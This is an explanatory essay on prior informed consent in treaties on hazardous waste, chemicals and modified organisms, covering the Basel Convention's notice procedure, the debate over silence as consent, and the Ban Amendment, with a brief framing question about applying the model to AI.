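# Prior informed consent: treaties that let importing states refuse hazardous transfers, and whether the model fits AI

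## Why some treaties let a state refuse and others only require consultation

Prior informed consent is a rule of international environmental law that allows a hazardous item to be exported only after the importing state's government has learned what it is and agreed to take it. Three treaties use the rule: the Basel Convention of 1989 on hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 on certain chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 on living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living things, such as seeds, that have a new combination of genetic material created through modern biotechnology.

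Prior informed consent gives the importing state a veto, a legal power to stop a transfer by refusing consent. A state that faces a hazard from across its border normally has only a right to hear about the danger and discuss it. Whether a veto would suit powerful AI models, which companies supply across borders, depends a good deal on why governments granted one for waste, chemicals and seeds.

### Notification, consultation and consent

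Suppose a company plans an oil refinery two kilometres from a border, where a fire or spill could reach the neighbouring state. International law might impose any of three duties on the host state. Notification requires it to tell the neighbour about the plan. Consultation requires it to discuss the plan with the neighbour, but the neighbour cannot forbid the project. Consent requires the project to wait until the neighbour agrees.

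For the refinery, the law generally requires only consultation. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, sets out the procedure in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The host state first assesses the risk. If the assessment points to significant harm across the border, the host must notify the neighbour and share the technical information behind the finding. It must then wait up to six months for the neighbour's reply before making its decision.

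Either government can ask for consultations, and the two must look for preventive measures that both can accept. They weigh the degree of risk against the refinery's importance to the host. They also consider what prevention would cost, who would pay for it, whether the company could build elsewhere, and what standards the neighbour applies to its own refineries. If the talks fail, the host may still authorise the project, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account, and the neighbour keeps any other legal rights it has. The commission explained that it let the host go ahead because stopping the project at that point would in effect give the neighbour a veto.

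These articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, writes Pemmaraju (2023), the commission's special rapporteur for the work, in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Espoo Convention, which is a binding treaty, follows much the same pattern. It requires environmental impact assessment across borders for listed projects, including crude oil refineries and thermal power stations. It has been in force since 10 September 1997 and has 45 parties, according to the United Nations' status page for the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991). The host state must notify its neighbour of the project, its possible effects across the border and the kind of decision to be made, and must allow reasonable time for a reply. The host must take due account of the neighbour's response, but it makes the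 final decision.

If a recycling firm across the border offers to take the refinery's tarry residue once it is running, the neighbouring state can refuse the shipment, although it could only object to the refinery and the hazard may be no greater. The treaty text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, requires written notice to the neighbour's competent authority, the government office that handles such notices. That office may agree, agree with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. The exporting state may not let the shipment start until the written consent has arrived.

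### The sovereignty explanation

The usual explanation is that a state refusing an import is using its authority over what enters its own territory, while a state vetoing a neighbour's project would be limiting what that neighbour may do at home.

The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957) is the best-known statement of the first half of this. France wanted to use water from a lake in the French Pyrenees to generate electricity. The planned diversion came to a quarter of the flow of the Carol, a river whose water was used by 18,000 farmers in Spain. Spain argued that France needed Spanish agreement before starting work.

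The tribunal reasoned that, under the Spanish claim, if the two governments could not agree, France would lose the right to act on its own territory because of "the unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State". The tribunal considered this an essential restriction on sovereignty, which it would accept only on clear and convincing evidence, and it found no such evidence in the treaties between the two countries or in general international law. It pointed out that the negotiators of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had rejected an initial draft that made prior agreement compulsory. France still had to consider Spanish interests in good faith and show a genuine concern to reconcile them with its own.

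The award leaves open whether Spain could have blocked a project that did serious damage, because the tribunal had accepted that the French scheme would not alter the waters of the Carol.

For imports, sovereignty supports a right to refuse. In the preamble to the Basel Convention, the parties recognise that every state has a "sovereign right to ban the entry or disposal" of foreign hazardous waste in its territory. *Prior informed consent and hazardous trade*, a doctoral dissertation from Stockholm, identifies three aims of this body of law: stronger control by importing states over hazardous flows, the protection of health and the environment, and the free movement of goods. It finds that these aims can conflict.

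This explanation is a little too simple, because an importer's refusal also restricts what the exporting state's government can allow in its own territory. A state could always turn a cargo away at its own border, but Basel also requires the exporting state to forbid its companies to ship waste to a country that has banned it or has not agreed in writing. That is roughly the kind of restriction that troubled the Lake Lanoux tribunal. The exporting state accepted it by joining the treaty, however, and it is fairly narrow. The refinery can keep running and can treat its residue at home or look for another taker. A neighbour's veto over the refinery itself would restrict the host state far more.

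The International Law Commission gave a practical reason of this kind as well as the legal one. The projects its articles cover are lawful and normally matter to the host's economic development, so the commission sought a balance between the two states' interests. Treaties probably treat the refinery and the lorry differently partly because of how much would be lost if a state refused, and not only because of sovereignty.

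### When the harm falls outside the importing state

The sovereignty explanation is harder to apply when the harm from a shipment spreads beyond the importing state. Suppose state B agrees to import a pesticide, and wind and rivers then carry it into state C, which is neither the exporter nor the importer. If B has the veto because it controls its own territory, then B cannot consent on C's behalf, and C is in the same position as the refinery's neighbour. The treaties are mostly consistent with this.

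Under Basel, the exporting state must also wait for written consent from every party that the shipment only crosses (a transit state), unless that state has waived the requirement. If it has, the shipment can go ahead if the transit state doesn't respond within sixty days. This fits the explanation, since the shipment enters the transit state's territory.

States disagree about transit by sea, where a coastal state has less control over who passes. The United Nations' status page for the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) reproduces declarations by Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom that the treaty does not require notice to any state, or its consent, when a ship is only exercising its navigation rights. Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela declared that the treaty protects their rights as coastal states, and Italy objected to those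 declarations. A leaking ship could do more damage to a coast than a sealed lorry does to a motorway, but on the German and British reading, the power to refuse depends on control of territory, and exposure to harm is not enough to create it.

The Basel parties agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste for disposal south of 60° South, the region around Antarctica, instead of requiring consent. There is no generally accepted government there to ask.

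The Stockholm Convention of 2001 provides similar evidence. It covers persistent organic pollutants, which are highly toxic, last for a long time, spread over long distances and build up in living things. Taoufiq-Cailliau notes in *Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions* that it has no consent procedure. Its parties instead prohibit, restrict or phase out the production, use and trade of the listed substances. One would expect this approach if a single importer's agreement could expose everybody else, although governments might also have chosen it because the chemicals are so toxic.

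Basel gives third states some indirect protection. An exporting state must block a shipment if it has reason to believe that the importer will not meet the standard of environmentally sound management, which means handling the waste in a way that protects people and the environment. This duty applies even when the importing government has consented. But the exporting state makes this judgement, and third states have no part in the procedure.

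### The three treaties in outline

Basel is the oldest of the three and has the most parties, 191 according to the United Nations. Negotiators adopted it on 22 March 1989, and it took effect on 5 May 1992. It requires consent for each proposed shipment of hazardous waste or of certain "other wastes", such as household rubbish.

The Rotterdam Convention dates from 10 September 1998 and has been in force since 24 February 2004. Taoufiq-Cailliau, a legal officer at the secretariat for the chemicals and waste treaties, put its membership at 165. The consent procedure applies to chemicals that the parties have added to a list. For each listed chemical, every party publishes an import response, which is a decision to accept, refuse or set conditions on future imports, and exporting parties must respect it.

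Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000. It took effect in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties. Its form of prior informed consent, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first import of a living modified organism (LMO) for release into the environment, for instance as seed for planting.

The United States is not a party to the Basel Convention, the Rotterdam Convention or the Cartagena Protocol. It signed Basel in March 1990 and Rotterdam in 1998 but ratified neither, and it never became a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena's parent treaty. Haiti is the only other country that signed Basel without ratifying it. Canada, Argentina and Australia are also not parties to Cartagena. All four countries are large crop exporters, so much of the trade in modified crops starts in countries that the protocol does not require to wait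 for an importer's agreement.

### From voluntary schemes to binding law

Consent became a serious proposal because companies were exporting goods their own governments considered too dangerous to sell at home. *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri, 1988) gives American examples. In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned domestic sales of children's sleepwear treated with TRIS, a flame retardant, after evidence that it caused cancer. Exports continued for more than a year, and about 2.4 million pieces went to Asia, Africa and South America. The pesticide trade was larger, and Mehri quotes an estimate that exports to developing countries in 1981 included 31 million pounds of products the United States had suspended or cancelled.

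Governments could leave buyers to look out for themselves, ban hazardous exports outright, or choose something in between, such as a system of notice and information exchange. Mehri placed prior informed consent between notice and a ban. Even notice was contentious. In January 1981, President Carter signed an order setting up a uniform notification system for exports of banned or significantly restricted products, but President Reagan revoked it a month later as too great a burden on industry. Consumer and environmental campaigners thought consent was probably the most effective control available, while the American agrochemical association called it "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic". Mehri thought consent was the best option, though not a complete solution.

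International bodies began with voluntary rules. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) followed in 1987 with its London Guidelines on trade in chemicals. At first both focused on exchanging information. In 1989 the two organisations added prior informed consent and began running a joint procedure, which was also voluntary. Nagai's *National Implementation Of The International Prior Informed Consent Procedures* records that a number of countries set up committees across several ministries during this period. Some governments therefore already had committees in place when the Rotterdam Convention made the procedure legally binding.

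Rules on hazardous waste went from guidelines to a binding treaty more quickly. UNEP's governing council adopted the Cairo Guidelines in June 1987, and less than two years later negotiators concluded the Basel Convention, which cites them in its preamble. The treaty changed the consequences of skipping the procedure, because a shipment without the required consent counts as illegal traffic, which the parties regard as a crime. For modified organisms, the parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to consider a protocol that would include advance informed agreement.

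### Four tests of consent

"Prior informed consent by a state" combines several conditions, and an arrangement can satisfy some of them but not others.

The importing state must consent before the item leaves, because a state notified only when the cargo arrives has to deal with goods already at the dock. Basel ordinarily requires a decision before each shipment and Cartagena before the first import, while a decision under Rotterdam covers all future imports of a listed chemical. A decision that covers later transfers saves both governments work, but it is reliable only if later imports are the same as what the officials assessed.

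Consent also has to be informed, and delivering documents is easier than evaluating them. Mehri reports that in 1986 the chairman of Malaysia's Pesticides Board said it lacked the expertise and equipment to study the effects of widespread pesticide use. The board had not carried out a single study in nine years. Elsewhere, an agriculture ministry might have a staff of one or two. Nagai describes this shortage of knowledge and resources as the main background to the consent procedures, which give importing governments information they could not easily gather themselves. But a government with complete information may still lack people who can judge whether a risk is acceptable given the local climate, farming practice and public health needs.

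The consent must come from a state. A buyer's agreement is not enough, because the buyer may profit from a deal whose risks fall on others. But a government can also agree to risks that the people exposed have not accepted. The Malaysian board registered the weedkiller paraquat for general use while several other countries banned or severely restricted it, and plantation workers sprayed it without protective clothing. Mehri cites a campaign group's figure of more than 1,200 deaths from paraquat in Malaysia after 1980, which includes suicides as well as accidents. Registering a pesticide for domestic use is a different decision from consenting to its import, but the same officials may well make both and overlook the same risks.

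Finally, the state must be able to withhold consent, which in law means that its refusal stops the transfer. The refinery's neighbour hears of the plan before the host decides, receives the risk assessment and replies as a government, but its refusal would not stop the project. The test also requires that a state be able to refuse in practice. A government may need the money or the goods too badly to refuse, or may have no way to catch a shipment that comes regardless. The treatment of silence also matters. When an importing state fails to answer a Basel notice, the waste stays where it is. If silence counted as agreement, an understaffed office would consent to every shipment whose notice it failed to answer.

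## The Basel Convention: consent to each waste shipment

An unanswered notice blocks a shipment under the Basel Convention, so an exporter may wait indefinitely for permission. In 2021 Russia proposed a deadline for replies, and the parties have argued since about how long an importing state should have and what should happen if it doesn't reply. The argument is mostly about Article 6, which sets out the consent procedure.

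### One shipment through Article 6

Suppose the refinery near the border finds a plant that can recover oil from its tarry residue, and the lorries have to cross a third country to reach it. Before shipping the residue, the refinery needs a contract with the plant that specifies environmentally sound management.

Under the treaty text published by InforMEA, either the exporting state or the refinery then writes a notice, which must go through the exporting state's competent authority, so at least one government knows about the shipment from the start. The notice must describe the shipment's effects on health and the environment in a language that the importing state accepts. The authorities of the importing state and the transit state each receive one.

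The importing state can consent, consent with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. Article 6 sets no deadline for its response and doesn't require the state to acknowledge the notice, so a refinery that hears nothing can't tell whether officials are studying the file or never received it.

The transit state must acknowledge the notice promptly and has 60 days to give one of the same four answers. Unless the transit state has waived written consent, this deadline has little force, because the exporting state must keep waiting after it passes.

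The lorries can leave once the exporting state has it in writing that the refinery holds the necessary consent and that the importing state has confirmed the contract. The importing and transit states may also require insurance, a bond or another guarantee. Each person who takes charge of the waste signs a movement document that travels with it. The plant reports to the refinery and the exporting state's authority when the waste arrives, and again when it has finished disposing of it, which under Basel can mean recycling it. If no report comes, the refinery or the exporting state must tell the importing state. The plant writes these reports itself, and Article 6 does not require an inspector to check them.

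Governments do not always class the same waste as hazardous. If only the importing state classes the residue as hazardous, the duty to notify moves to the plant and its government, because the refinery's government may see no reason to treat the load differently from other cargo.

Article 6 allows a general notification to cover repeated shipments for up to 12 months if the states concerned agree in writing. A refinery that sends a load every week would otherwise need about fifty notices a year. The waste must have the same physical and chemical characteristics each time, go to the same plant and pass through the same customs offices. A government can make its agreement depend on receiving further information, such as exact quantities or a regular list of loads. Under a general notification, the importing state relies on later loads being the same as the first.

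A government can announce an import ban instead of deciding on each shipment. Malaysia reported in June 2026 that it had banned all imports of electronic waste, according to the *Summary report, 23–26 June 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

### Enforcing a refusal

Under the Basel Convention, the main responsibility for enforcing a refusal falls on the exporting state, which has authority over the exporter and can stop a shipment before it leaves. A refusal would be much less effective if the importing state had to enforce it alone, at its own ports. Every party must also have national laws to prevent and punish illegal traffic in waste.

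The Basel Convention defines illegal traffic broadly, to include shipments made without notice or consent, shipments with consent obtained through fraud, shipments that differ materially from their documents, and deliberate dumping. An exporter therefore can't rely on consent it got by describing the waste as less hazardous than it is.

The treaty may require the exporting state to have waste taken back even after it has arrived. Article 8 covers lawful shipments that can't be completed as planned, for instance because the plant closes while the waste is in transit. If nobody can arrange sound disposal elsewhere within 90 days of the importing state reporting the problem, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back.

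Under Article 9, which state must deal with illegally shipped waste depends on who was at fault. If the exporter or the company that produced the waste was at fault, the exporting state must have the waste returned within 30 days of learning of the illegal shipment, or within another period agreed by the states concerned. It must bring the waste back itself if necessary, and may arrange disposal some other way only if return is impracticable. If the importer or the disposal company was at fault, the importing state must ensure that the waste is disposed of. If nobody can establish who was responsible, the governments must cooperate to dispose of the waste in an environmentally sound way as soon as possible.

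Holding the importing state responsible for its own companies is reasonable, but it means the waste stays if a local buyer forged the permit. A government that failed to notice the forgery may also be unable to treat the waste. An exporter facing an expensive return journey has a reason to blame the buyer, too.

### Non-parties and the OECD system

Basel forbids its parties from trading the wastes it covers with non-parties. Without this rule, exporters could avoid the consent procedure by sending waste to a country outside the treaty. Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements that parties make with non-parties or with one another. Their provisions must be no less environmentally sound than Basel's, with particular regard to the interests of developing countries. Parties must notify the treaty's secretariat of these agreements, but Article 11 does not require anyone to approve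 them.

The best-known arrangement of this kind is a decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states. The decision covers waste sent for recovery, such as recycling. The United States belongs to the OECD but not to Basel, so American companies can trade this waste under the decision with Basel parties that would otherwise have to refuse it.

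The OECD procedure is faster than Basel's. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022) notes that importing countries have 30 days to respond. It also mentions "pre-consented facilities", plants that the importing state has cleared in advance to receive certain waste. Under the OECD decision, silence can count as consent, so a shipment may lawfully leave if an authority does not object in time.

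Article 11 refers to environmental soundness and does not require the same paperwork. One could still argue that an agreement that accepts silence in place of a written answer falls short, because the written answer is itself the protection. Among states with staffed offices and well-regulated plants, thirty days of silence probably does mean that officials had no objection. It would be much weaker evidence from an office as short of expertise as Malaysia's pesticide board was in the 1980s.

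The European Union (EU) already treats countries differently depending on whether they follow the OECD decision. From 21 November 2026, it will ban plastic waste exports to countries that do not follow it, according to the Council of the EU's *Fifteenth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026).

### Where the procedure strains

Competent authorities now have more notices to handle. Since January 2025, for example, the consent procedure has applied to all electronic waste, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records. Switzerland argued in June 2026 that it becomes more important for the procedure to run smoothly as the parties extend it to more kinds of waste.

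Some notices probably go unanswered for lack of staff, but others may go to the wrong place. Mexico asked for an online tool that would let governments update their authorities' contact details in real time. The African Group, which negotiates for the African parties, wanted the treaty bodies to clarify what counts as a lack of response, and over what period. It also asked which supporting documents are compulsory. If authorities differ on this, an exporter may send a file it believes is complete and then be asked for more documents.

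Each transit state that has not waived written consent can also hold up a shipment by not replying. If a route crosses four such states and each independently answers nine notices out of ten, all four will answer only about two-thirds of the time, and the importing state must consent as well. The parties' 2025 conference added a question to their annual reporting form about how each government applies the term "transit" in practice, which suggests that they do not all apply it the same way. Panama, whose canal carries many other countries' containers, wanted transit states to have access to container information so they could track shipments.

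Changes of route can cause problems even for a careful exporter. A general notification names particular customs offices, and every transit state on the route must have had notice. If a shipping line diverts to another country's port because the planned one is congested, the waste may enter a state that received no notice. On a literal reading of Article 9, that is illegal traffic, even if the exporter did not know of the change. The EU, Iran and the Dominican Republic wanted the parties to consider procedures for re-routing.

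Mali called for electronic notices and real-time tracking to replace paper documents, and a separate working group is studying how to do this. In 2025 the parties recommended that governments start by linking national systems rather than building one central platform, but Cameroon, which had built its own electronic system, reported trouble connecting it to others. Electronic forms should help with lost documents and with tracking, but a notice that arrives instantly can still go unread. In June 2026 the EU similarly called digitalisation "only one part of the solution".

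### Russia's proposed deadline

The Basel Convention's secretariat circulated the text of Russia's amendment on 19 January 2021, though the amendment is often dated to 2022, when the parties first debated it. In June 2022 the conference postponed a decision until its next meeting, in 2023, and then again until 2025. The secretariat's page *Proposal to amend paragraph 2 of Article 6* lists these dates.

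The original proposal gave an importing state 30 days to respond. It also replaced a comma with "or". Russia presented this as an editorial change, but the European Commission thought it would create legal uncertainty. Russia later revised the proposal, and by 2025 the limit was 90 days.

The amendment would have had a limited effect. An importing state could have met the deadline without deciding anything, because asking for more information is one of the four permitted answers. A state that missed the deadline would have broken the treaty, but the waste would still have been kept out. Russia proposed to change only the sentence about the importing state's reply, so the exporting state would still have had to wait for written consent.

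In 2022 the European Commission objected mainly to the procedure. EU law already set a 30-day limit for importing countries in most cases, and the Commission conceded that the amendment would not harm the EU's interests. But an amendment to the main text needs ratification by three-quarters of the parties, which the Commission put at 141 states, and it binds only those that ratify it. The parties have amended the main text only once, with the Ban Amendment, which forbids exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones. It took from 1995 to 2019 to enter into force. The Council of the EU (2025) repeated the complaint about a lengthy process and said the change offered little or no added value.

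In the 2025 debate, several developing countries supported the 90-day limit and several rich countries opposed it, although one might expect rich exporters to want speed and poor importers to want time. Supporters included South Africa, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Uganda, Brazil, Iran and the Arab Group, while opponents included the EU, Switzerland, Norway, the United Kingdom, Japan, New Zealand, Ukraine and Trinidad and Tobago (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 4 May 2025*, 2025). Zambia welcomed the proposal but insisted that silence must not count as consent, a point on which India agreed. Russia's sponsorship may explain some of the opposition, although the stated objections were about the proposal's merits and the difficulty of amending the treaty. The Basel Convention secretariat's *Proposed amendments* page still lists Russia's text as under consideration.

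### The working group and the June 2026 meeting

The parties have meanwhile tried to improve the procedure without amending the treaty. They decided to begin this work in June 2022, at the meeting that first postponed Russia's proposal. In 2023 they set up a small working group, open to all parties, to work between conferences on identifying problems and recommending solutions. France led the work on the group's first report.

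The 2025 conference adopted recommendations based on that report. They cover the exchange of information between authorities, the authorities' capacity, transit, decision-making, financial guarantees and transport by sea. Many of the measures are training or requests for information, including one for governments' views on defined time limits. The Basel Convention's *Call for information* lists submissions from only fifteen respondents, counting the EU and its member states as one, although the treaty has 191 parties.

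The next discussion took place in Geneva from 23 to 26 June 2026, at a meeting of the Open-ended Working Group, which prepares decisions for the full conference. Delegates had a draft report with further options for improving the procedure. The African Group asked for guidance on tacit consent, where silence counts as agreement after a set period. The EU also wanted to discuss unanswered notices, as well as guidance on when a transit state's written consent is unnecessary. It objected that the work should go beyond collecting and sharing information. Argentina wanted to diagnose the existing procedures first.

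Delegates broadly agreed to take the options in stages but adopted none of them. They took note of the draft and asked the small working group to update it for the next conference, which the parties have provisionally scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City.

### Should silence ever count as consent?

The exporters' complaint about delay is partly environmental. Basel generally allows a shipment only if the exporting state lacks suitable facilities or the importing state's industry needs the waste as a raw material. In the first case, delay keeps the waste in a country that cannot treat it properly. The Maldives pointed out in June 2026 that many small island states rely on sending their hazardous waste abroad. This reliance may help explain why many developing countries wanted a deadline, since a country that receives one kind of hazardous waste may need to export another.

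Importing states need the time, however, because officials have to find out whether the plant can handle the residue and whether the contract is genuine. They may have to do this alongside several other jobs. The secretariat can put a government in touch with consultants who will examine a notice, but it does not pay them.

A duty to reply seems easier to justify than a rule that treats silence as consent. If importing states had to acknowledge each notice and answer within, say, 90 days, exporters would know when to expect a decision and governments could still keep the waste out. Under tacit consent, if an overworked office failed to answer, the people who live near the plant would bear the consequences instead of the exporter. Tacit consent is easier to defend where officials have already done the checks, as with a plant approved in advance, or where the waste only passes through. Even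 in transit, though, waste could spill and do damage in a state whose officials never read the notice.

The guidance that the African Group requested could help governments where the treaty already treats silence as consent, such as when a transit state has waived the requirement for written consent. It could not safely go much further, because Article 6 requires the importing state's written consent and guidance cannot override the treaty. The request also doesn't necessarily mean that the group wants more tacit consent, since clearer rules could equally limit it.

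Money may matter more than either rule. The 2025 conference asked governments how they handle and recover the costs of processing notices. If exporters paid fees that covered the cost of a proper review, an importing state could hire more people to answer the notices, whereas a deadline alone would not add any staff.

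## The Basel Ban Amendment and doubts about poor states' consent

Many developing countries doubted that a poor state's consent was reliable when a rich country offered it waste, so they pressed for a rule that would stop such exports even if the importing state agreed. The result was the Ban Amendment, which took effect in 2019. Its supporters often pointed to waste deals in West Africa in the late 1980s. In the two best-known cases, nobody asked Nigeria's government about the waste sent to Koko, while Guinea-Bissau's government was itself negotiating a deal.

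### Koko and Guinea-Bissau

Between May 1987 and April 1988, an Italian businessman, Gianfranco Raffaeli, sent five shipments of chemical waste to the small Nigerian port of Koko. According to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*, he told port officials that it was material for the building trade. He paid a local man, Sunday Nana, $50 a month to store it behind Nana's house. The waste totaled about 3,500 tonnes and included PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

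Nana probably didn't know what he was storing. The Environment & Society Portal calls him an "unsuspecting farmer" and reports that the drums leaked into the soil and groundwater and made several villagers seriously ill. Some officials may have known more, since the Christian Science Monitor's *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping* says corrupt port officials helped the Italian firm. Ladapo (2013), in *The Contribution of Cartoonists to Environmental Debates in Nigeria*, credits Nigerian students in Pisa with exposing the dump by translating Italian press reports and sending them to news agencies at home. Nigeria then recalled its ambassador from Rome and threatened to execute the importers, and Italy eventually took the waste back.

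Koko is mainly a case of smuggling. Basel's consent procedure would have made the shipments illegal, so the case supports better inspection at least as much as it supports a ban.

Guinea-Bissau is a harder case for defenders of consent, because the waste companies approached the government itself. In July 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Dumping on Africa* reported an offer of $40 a ton to take 15 million tons, or $600 million in total. ICSF's *World News*, a newsletter for fishworkers' groups, described an American company's request to export three to six million tons for about $120 million, which was more than the country's annual national product and about half its debt. The two reports may describe different stages of the negotiations, or different deals. The proposed site was on the coast and had very absorbent soil, and tides regularly flooded nearly a third of the country.

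The government withdrew in 1988. In *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism?*, Montgomery attributes the withdrawal to political pressure, especially from overseas, rather than to any finding that the environmental risks outweighed the money.

### From Bamako to the Ban Amendment

Developing countries tried to put a ban into the Basel Convention itself in 1989. The United States and some other rich countries blocked it, which any single country could do because the negotiators worked by consensus. The African Group walked out and said it would write its own treaty, according to *Country Status*, a record kept by the Basel Action Network, which campaigned for the ban.

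African states adopted that treaty, the Bamako Convention, in Mali on 29 January 1991, and it took effect on 22 April 1998. It prohibits importing any hazardous waste into Africa, including radioactive waste, which Basel leaves to other agreements. It also covers products that governments have banned or withdrawn for health or environmental reasons. According to UNEP, the parties later declared that importing hazardous waste into Africa was "a crime against humanity".

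Bamako regulates imports and puts no duty on exporting states such as Italy or the United States. Basel requires its parties to respect import bans that other states announce, which can give Bamako parties some help from exporters, but a state must first join Bamako or announce its own ban. Basel Action Network counts 28 Bamako parties, and neither Nigeria nor Guinea-Bissau is among them.

On 25 March 1994, in Decision II/12, all 66 Basel parties agreed that OECD countries would stop sending hazardous waste to non-OECD countries. The ban applied immediately to waste for final disposal and from 31 December 1997 to waste for recycling. Opponents argued that the decision was not legally binding, so on 22 September 1995 the parties adopted the ban as an amendment to the treaty in Decision III/1. Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment* names the United States, South Korea, Australia, Canada and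 an industry lobby as opponents. The United States was not a party, so it could no longer block a consensus.

The amendment took 24 years to enter into force, partly because governments disagreed about how to count ratifications. The treaty required three-quarters of the parties to ratify but did not say clearly which parties counted. If only the 87 parties at the time of adoption counted, the ban needed 66 ratifications. If all current parties counted, the threshold could rise with each new member, and with the 178 parties of 2011 it would have been 134.

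The president of the ninth conference asked governments to look for a way forward, and Indonesia and Switzerland offered to lead the work, according to the Basel Convention's secretariat. The tenth conference, in Cartagena, Colombia, settled the matter in October 2011 by adopting the lower count. Campaigners called the deal a "major breakthrough" in a press release carried by Common Dreams (2011).

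Even so, the ban took another eight years to enter into force, because only ratifications from the 87 parties to the convention in 1995 counted, as Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* explains. Croatia ratified on 6 September 2019, and the amendment took effect ninety days later, on 5 December. By then 98 countries had ratified, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law*.

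### What Article 4A forbids and whom it binds

The amendment added Article 4A to the treaty. The article bans hazardous waste exports from Annex VII countries (members of the OECD and the EU, and Liechtenstein) to all other states. If the refinery with the tarry residue is in France, it may not send the residue to a plant in Ghana, even if Ghana's government consents in writing. It may still send the residue to Türkiye, an OECD member, through the ordinary consent procedure. A refinery in India could ship to Ghana with consent, because India is not an Annex VII country.

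The ban is slightly narrower for recycling than for final disposal. In the treaty text published by InforMEA, the ban on exports for disposal covers all hazardous waste, including waste that only one of the states concerned classes as hazardous under its own law. For recycling and other recovery, the ban covers only waste that is hazardous under the treaty's own lists. Household rubbish and Basel's other non-hazardous categories remain under the consent procedure.

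The ban binds only the parties that have accepted it. There were 104 in spring 2026, counting the EU as one. The most recent listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* is the Dominican Republic, which accepted in March 2024. Six Basel parties in the Annex VII group have not accepted it: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Japan can therefore still send hazardous waste to a developing country that consents. The Waigani Convention of 1995 separately bars Australia and New Zealand from exporting hazardous waste to Pacific island countries.

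Acceptance matters much less for the countries the ban is meant to protect. The ban places no duties on importing states, as the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* points out, although they may have import bans of their own. India has not accepted the amendment, but France must still refuse to send it hazardous waste, so an Indian recycler can lose a supplier.

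### Need, and the charge of paternalism

The argument for the ban is that a government's consent protects its people only if the government can afford to refuse and its officials are honest, can judge the waste, and represent the people who would be harmed. But a ban on a whole class of trade is justified only if consent fails often enough, and badly enough, to outweigh what is lost when the ban blocks sound deals.

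The offer to Guinea-Bissau shows how financial need can distort the choice. An indebted government would find it very hard to refuse more than a year's national income, especially when the money comes immediately and any groundwater contamination might not appear until later. A UN report, CEP's *Waste Trade in the Wider Caribbean Region*, describes this as a choice between short-term economic gain and the health of future generations.

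The obvious objection is that this is paternalism. Poor governments also agree to mines, dams and loans on hard terms, and foreigners don't usually treat their agreement as worthless. Guinea-Bissau might have spent the money on hospitals. Montgomery's account is awkward for supporters of the ban, since overseas pressure seems to have ended the deal before the government had worked out whether it was a good one. Poor countries could also refuse. Greenpeace had recorded more than 50 plans to ship American and European waste to developing countries in the previous year, and the intended recipients had rejected most of them.

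The price weakens this objection. Guinea, Guinea-Bissau's neighbour, received about $40 a ton for incinerator ash from Philadelphia. Disposal that met American rules might have cost $1,000 a ton, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West's Waste Dumping Stirs Africa Controversy*. Cheaper land and labour may explain some of that gap, but much of it probably came from omitting the safeguards that made American disposal expensive. A government that accepts $40 a ton may later have to pay many times that to clean up the waste.

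A collective ban can also help governments that want to refuse waste. If one country turns a broker away, the broker can try a poorer neighbour, so each government may worry that refusing will only send the money elsewhere. This could explain why so many developing countries wanted to ban shipments that each could already refuse. But India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Viet Nam have not accepted the amendment, and the charge of paternalism has more force in their case.

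### Bribery and missing expertise

Consent is also unreliable if a company can buy it. In June 1988 the authorities in Congo arrested three senior officials over an agreement to import a million tons of industrial waste, from which each stood to make $4 million. The deal came to light because a Rotterdam newspaper reported it. The government denied having agreed to anything. Those arrested included its director of the environment, whose office might well have received the notices under a treaty based on consent. Basel's rule against consent obtained through fraud helps only if somebody discovers the fraud.

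The ban deals with this by taking the decision away from the importing state's officials, but it depends on the exporting state's officials, who can also fail. Before Koko, Italy had not complied with OECD rules requiring companies to notify the authorities about hazardous waste, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

OECD membership is also a crude test of whether a government is honest or competent. Mexico, Colombia and Türkiye are members and can receive hazardous waste from France, while Singapore, which is not a member, cannot. A country becomes eligible by joining the OECD, whether or not its treatment plants have improved. Basel Action Network defends the rule because OECD countries produced an estimated 90 per cent of hazardous waste and had the most resources to deal with it at home. The rule also spares governments from having to grade each other's honesty. A list based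 on performance would be fairer, but the parties might never have agreed on who belonged on it.

Honest officials may still be unable to check what they are told. Malaysia's pesticide board had this problem in the 1980s, and so did many African governments. "We know very little about these toxic wastes," said Oumarou Youssoufou, who represented the Organisation of African Unity at the United Nations. Even an accurate notice about the Philadelphia ash sent to Guinea might not have been enough, because American rules did not strictly class the ash as hazardous, although they required special landfills for it. It reportedly killed plants on the island where the shipper dumped it, and children played on the heap.

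However, if the problem is a lack of expertise, a ban seems broader than necessary, because it also stops waste from going to well-run plants. Countries with large recycling industries could lose jobs and raw materials, and some waste might go to a worse plant in a rich country.

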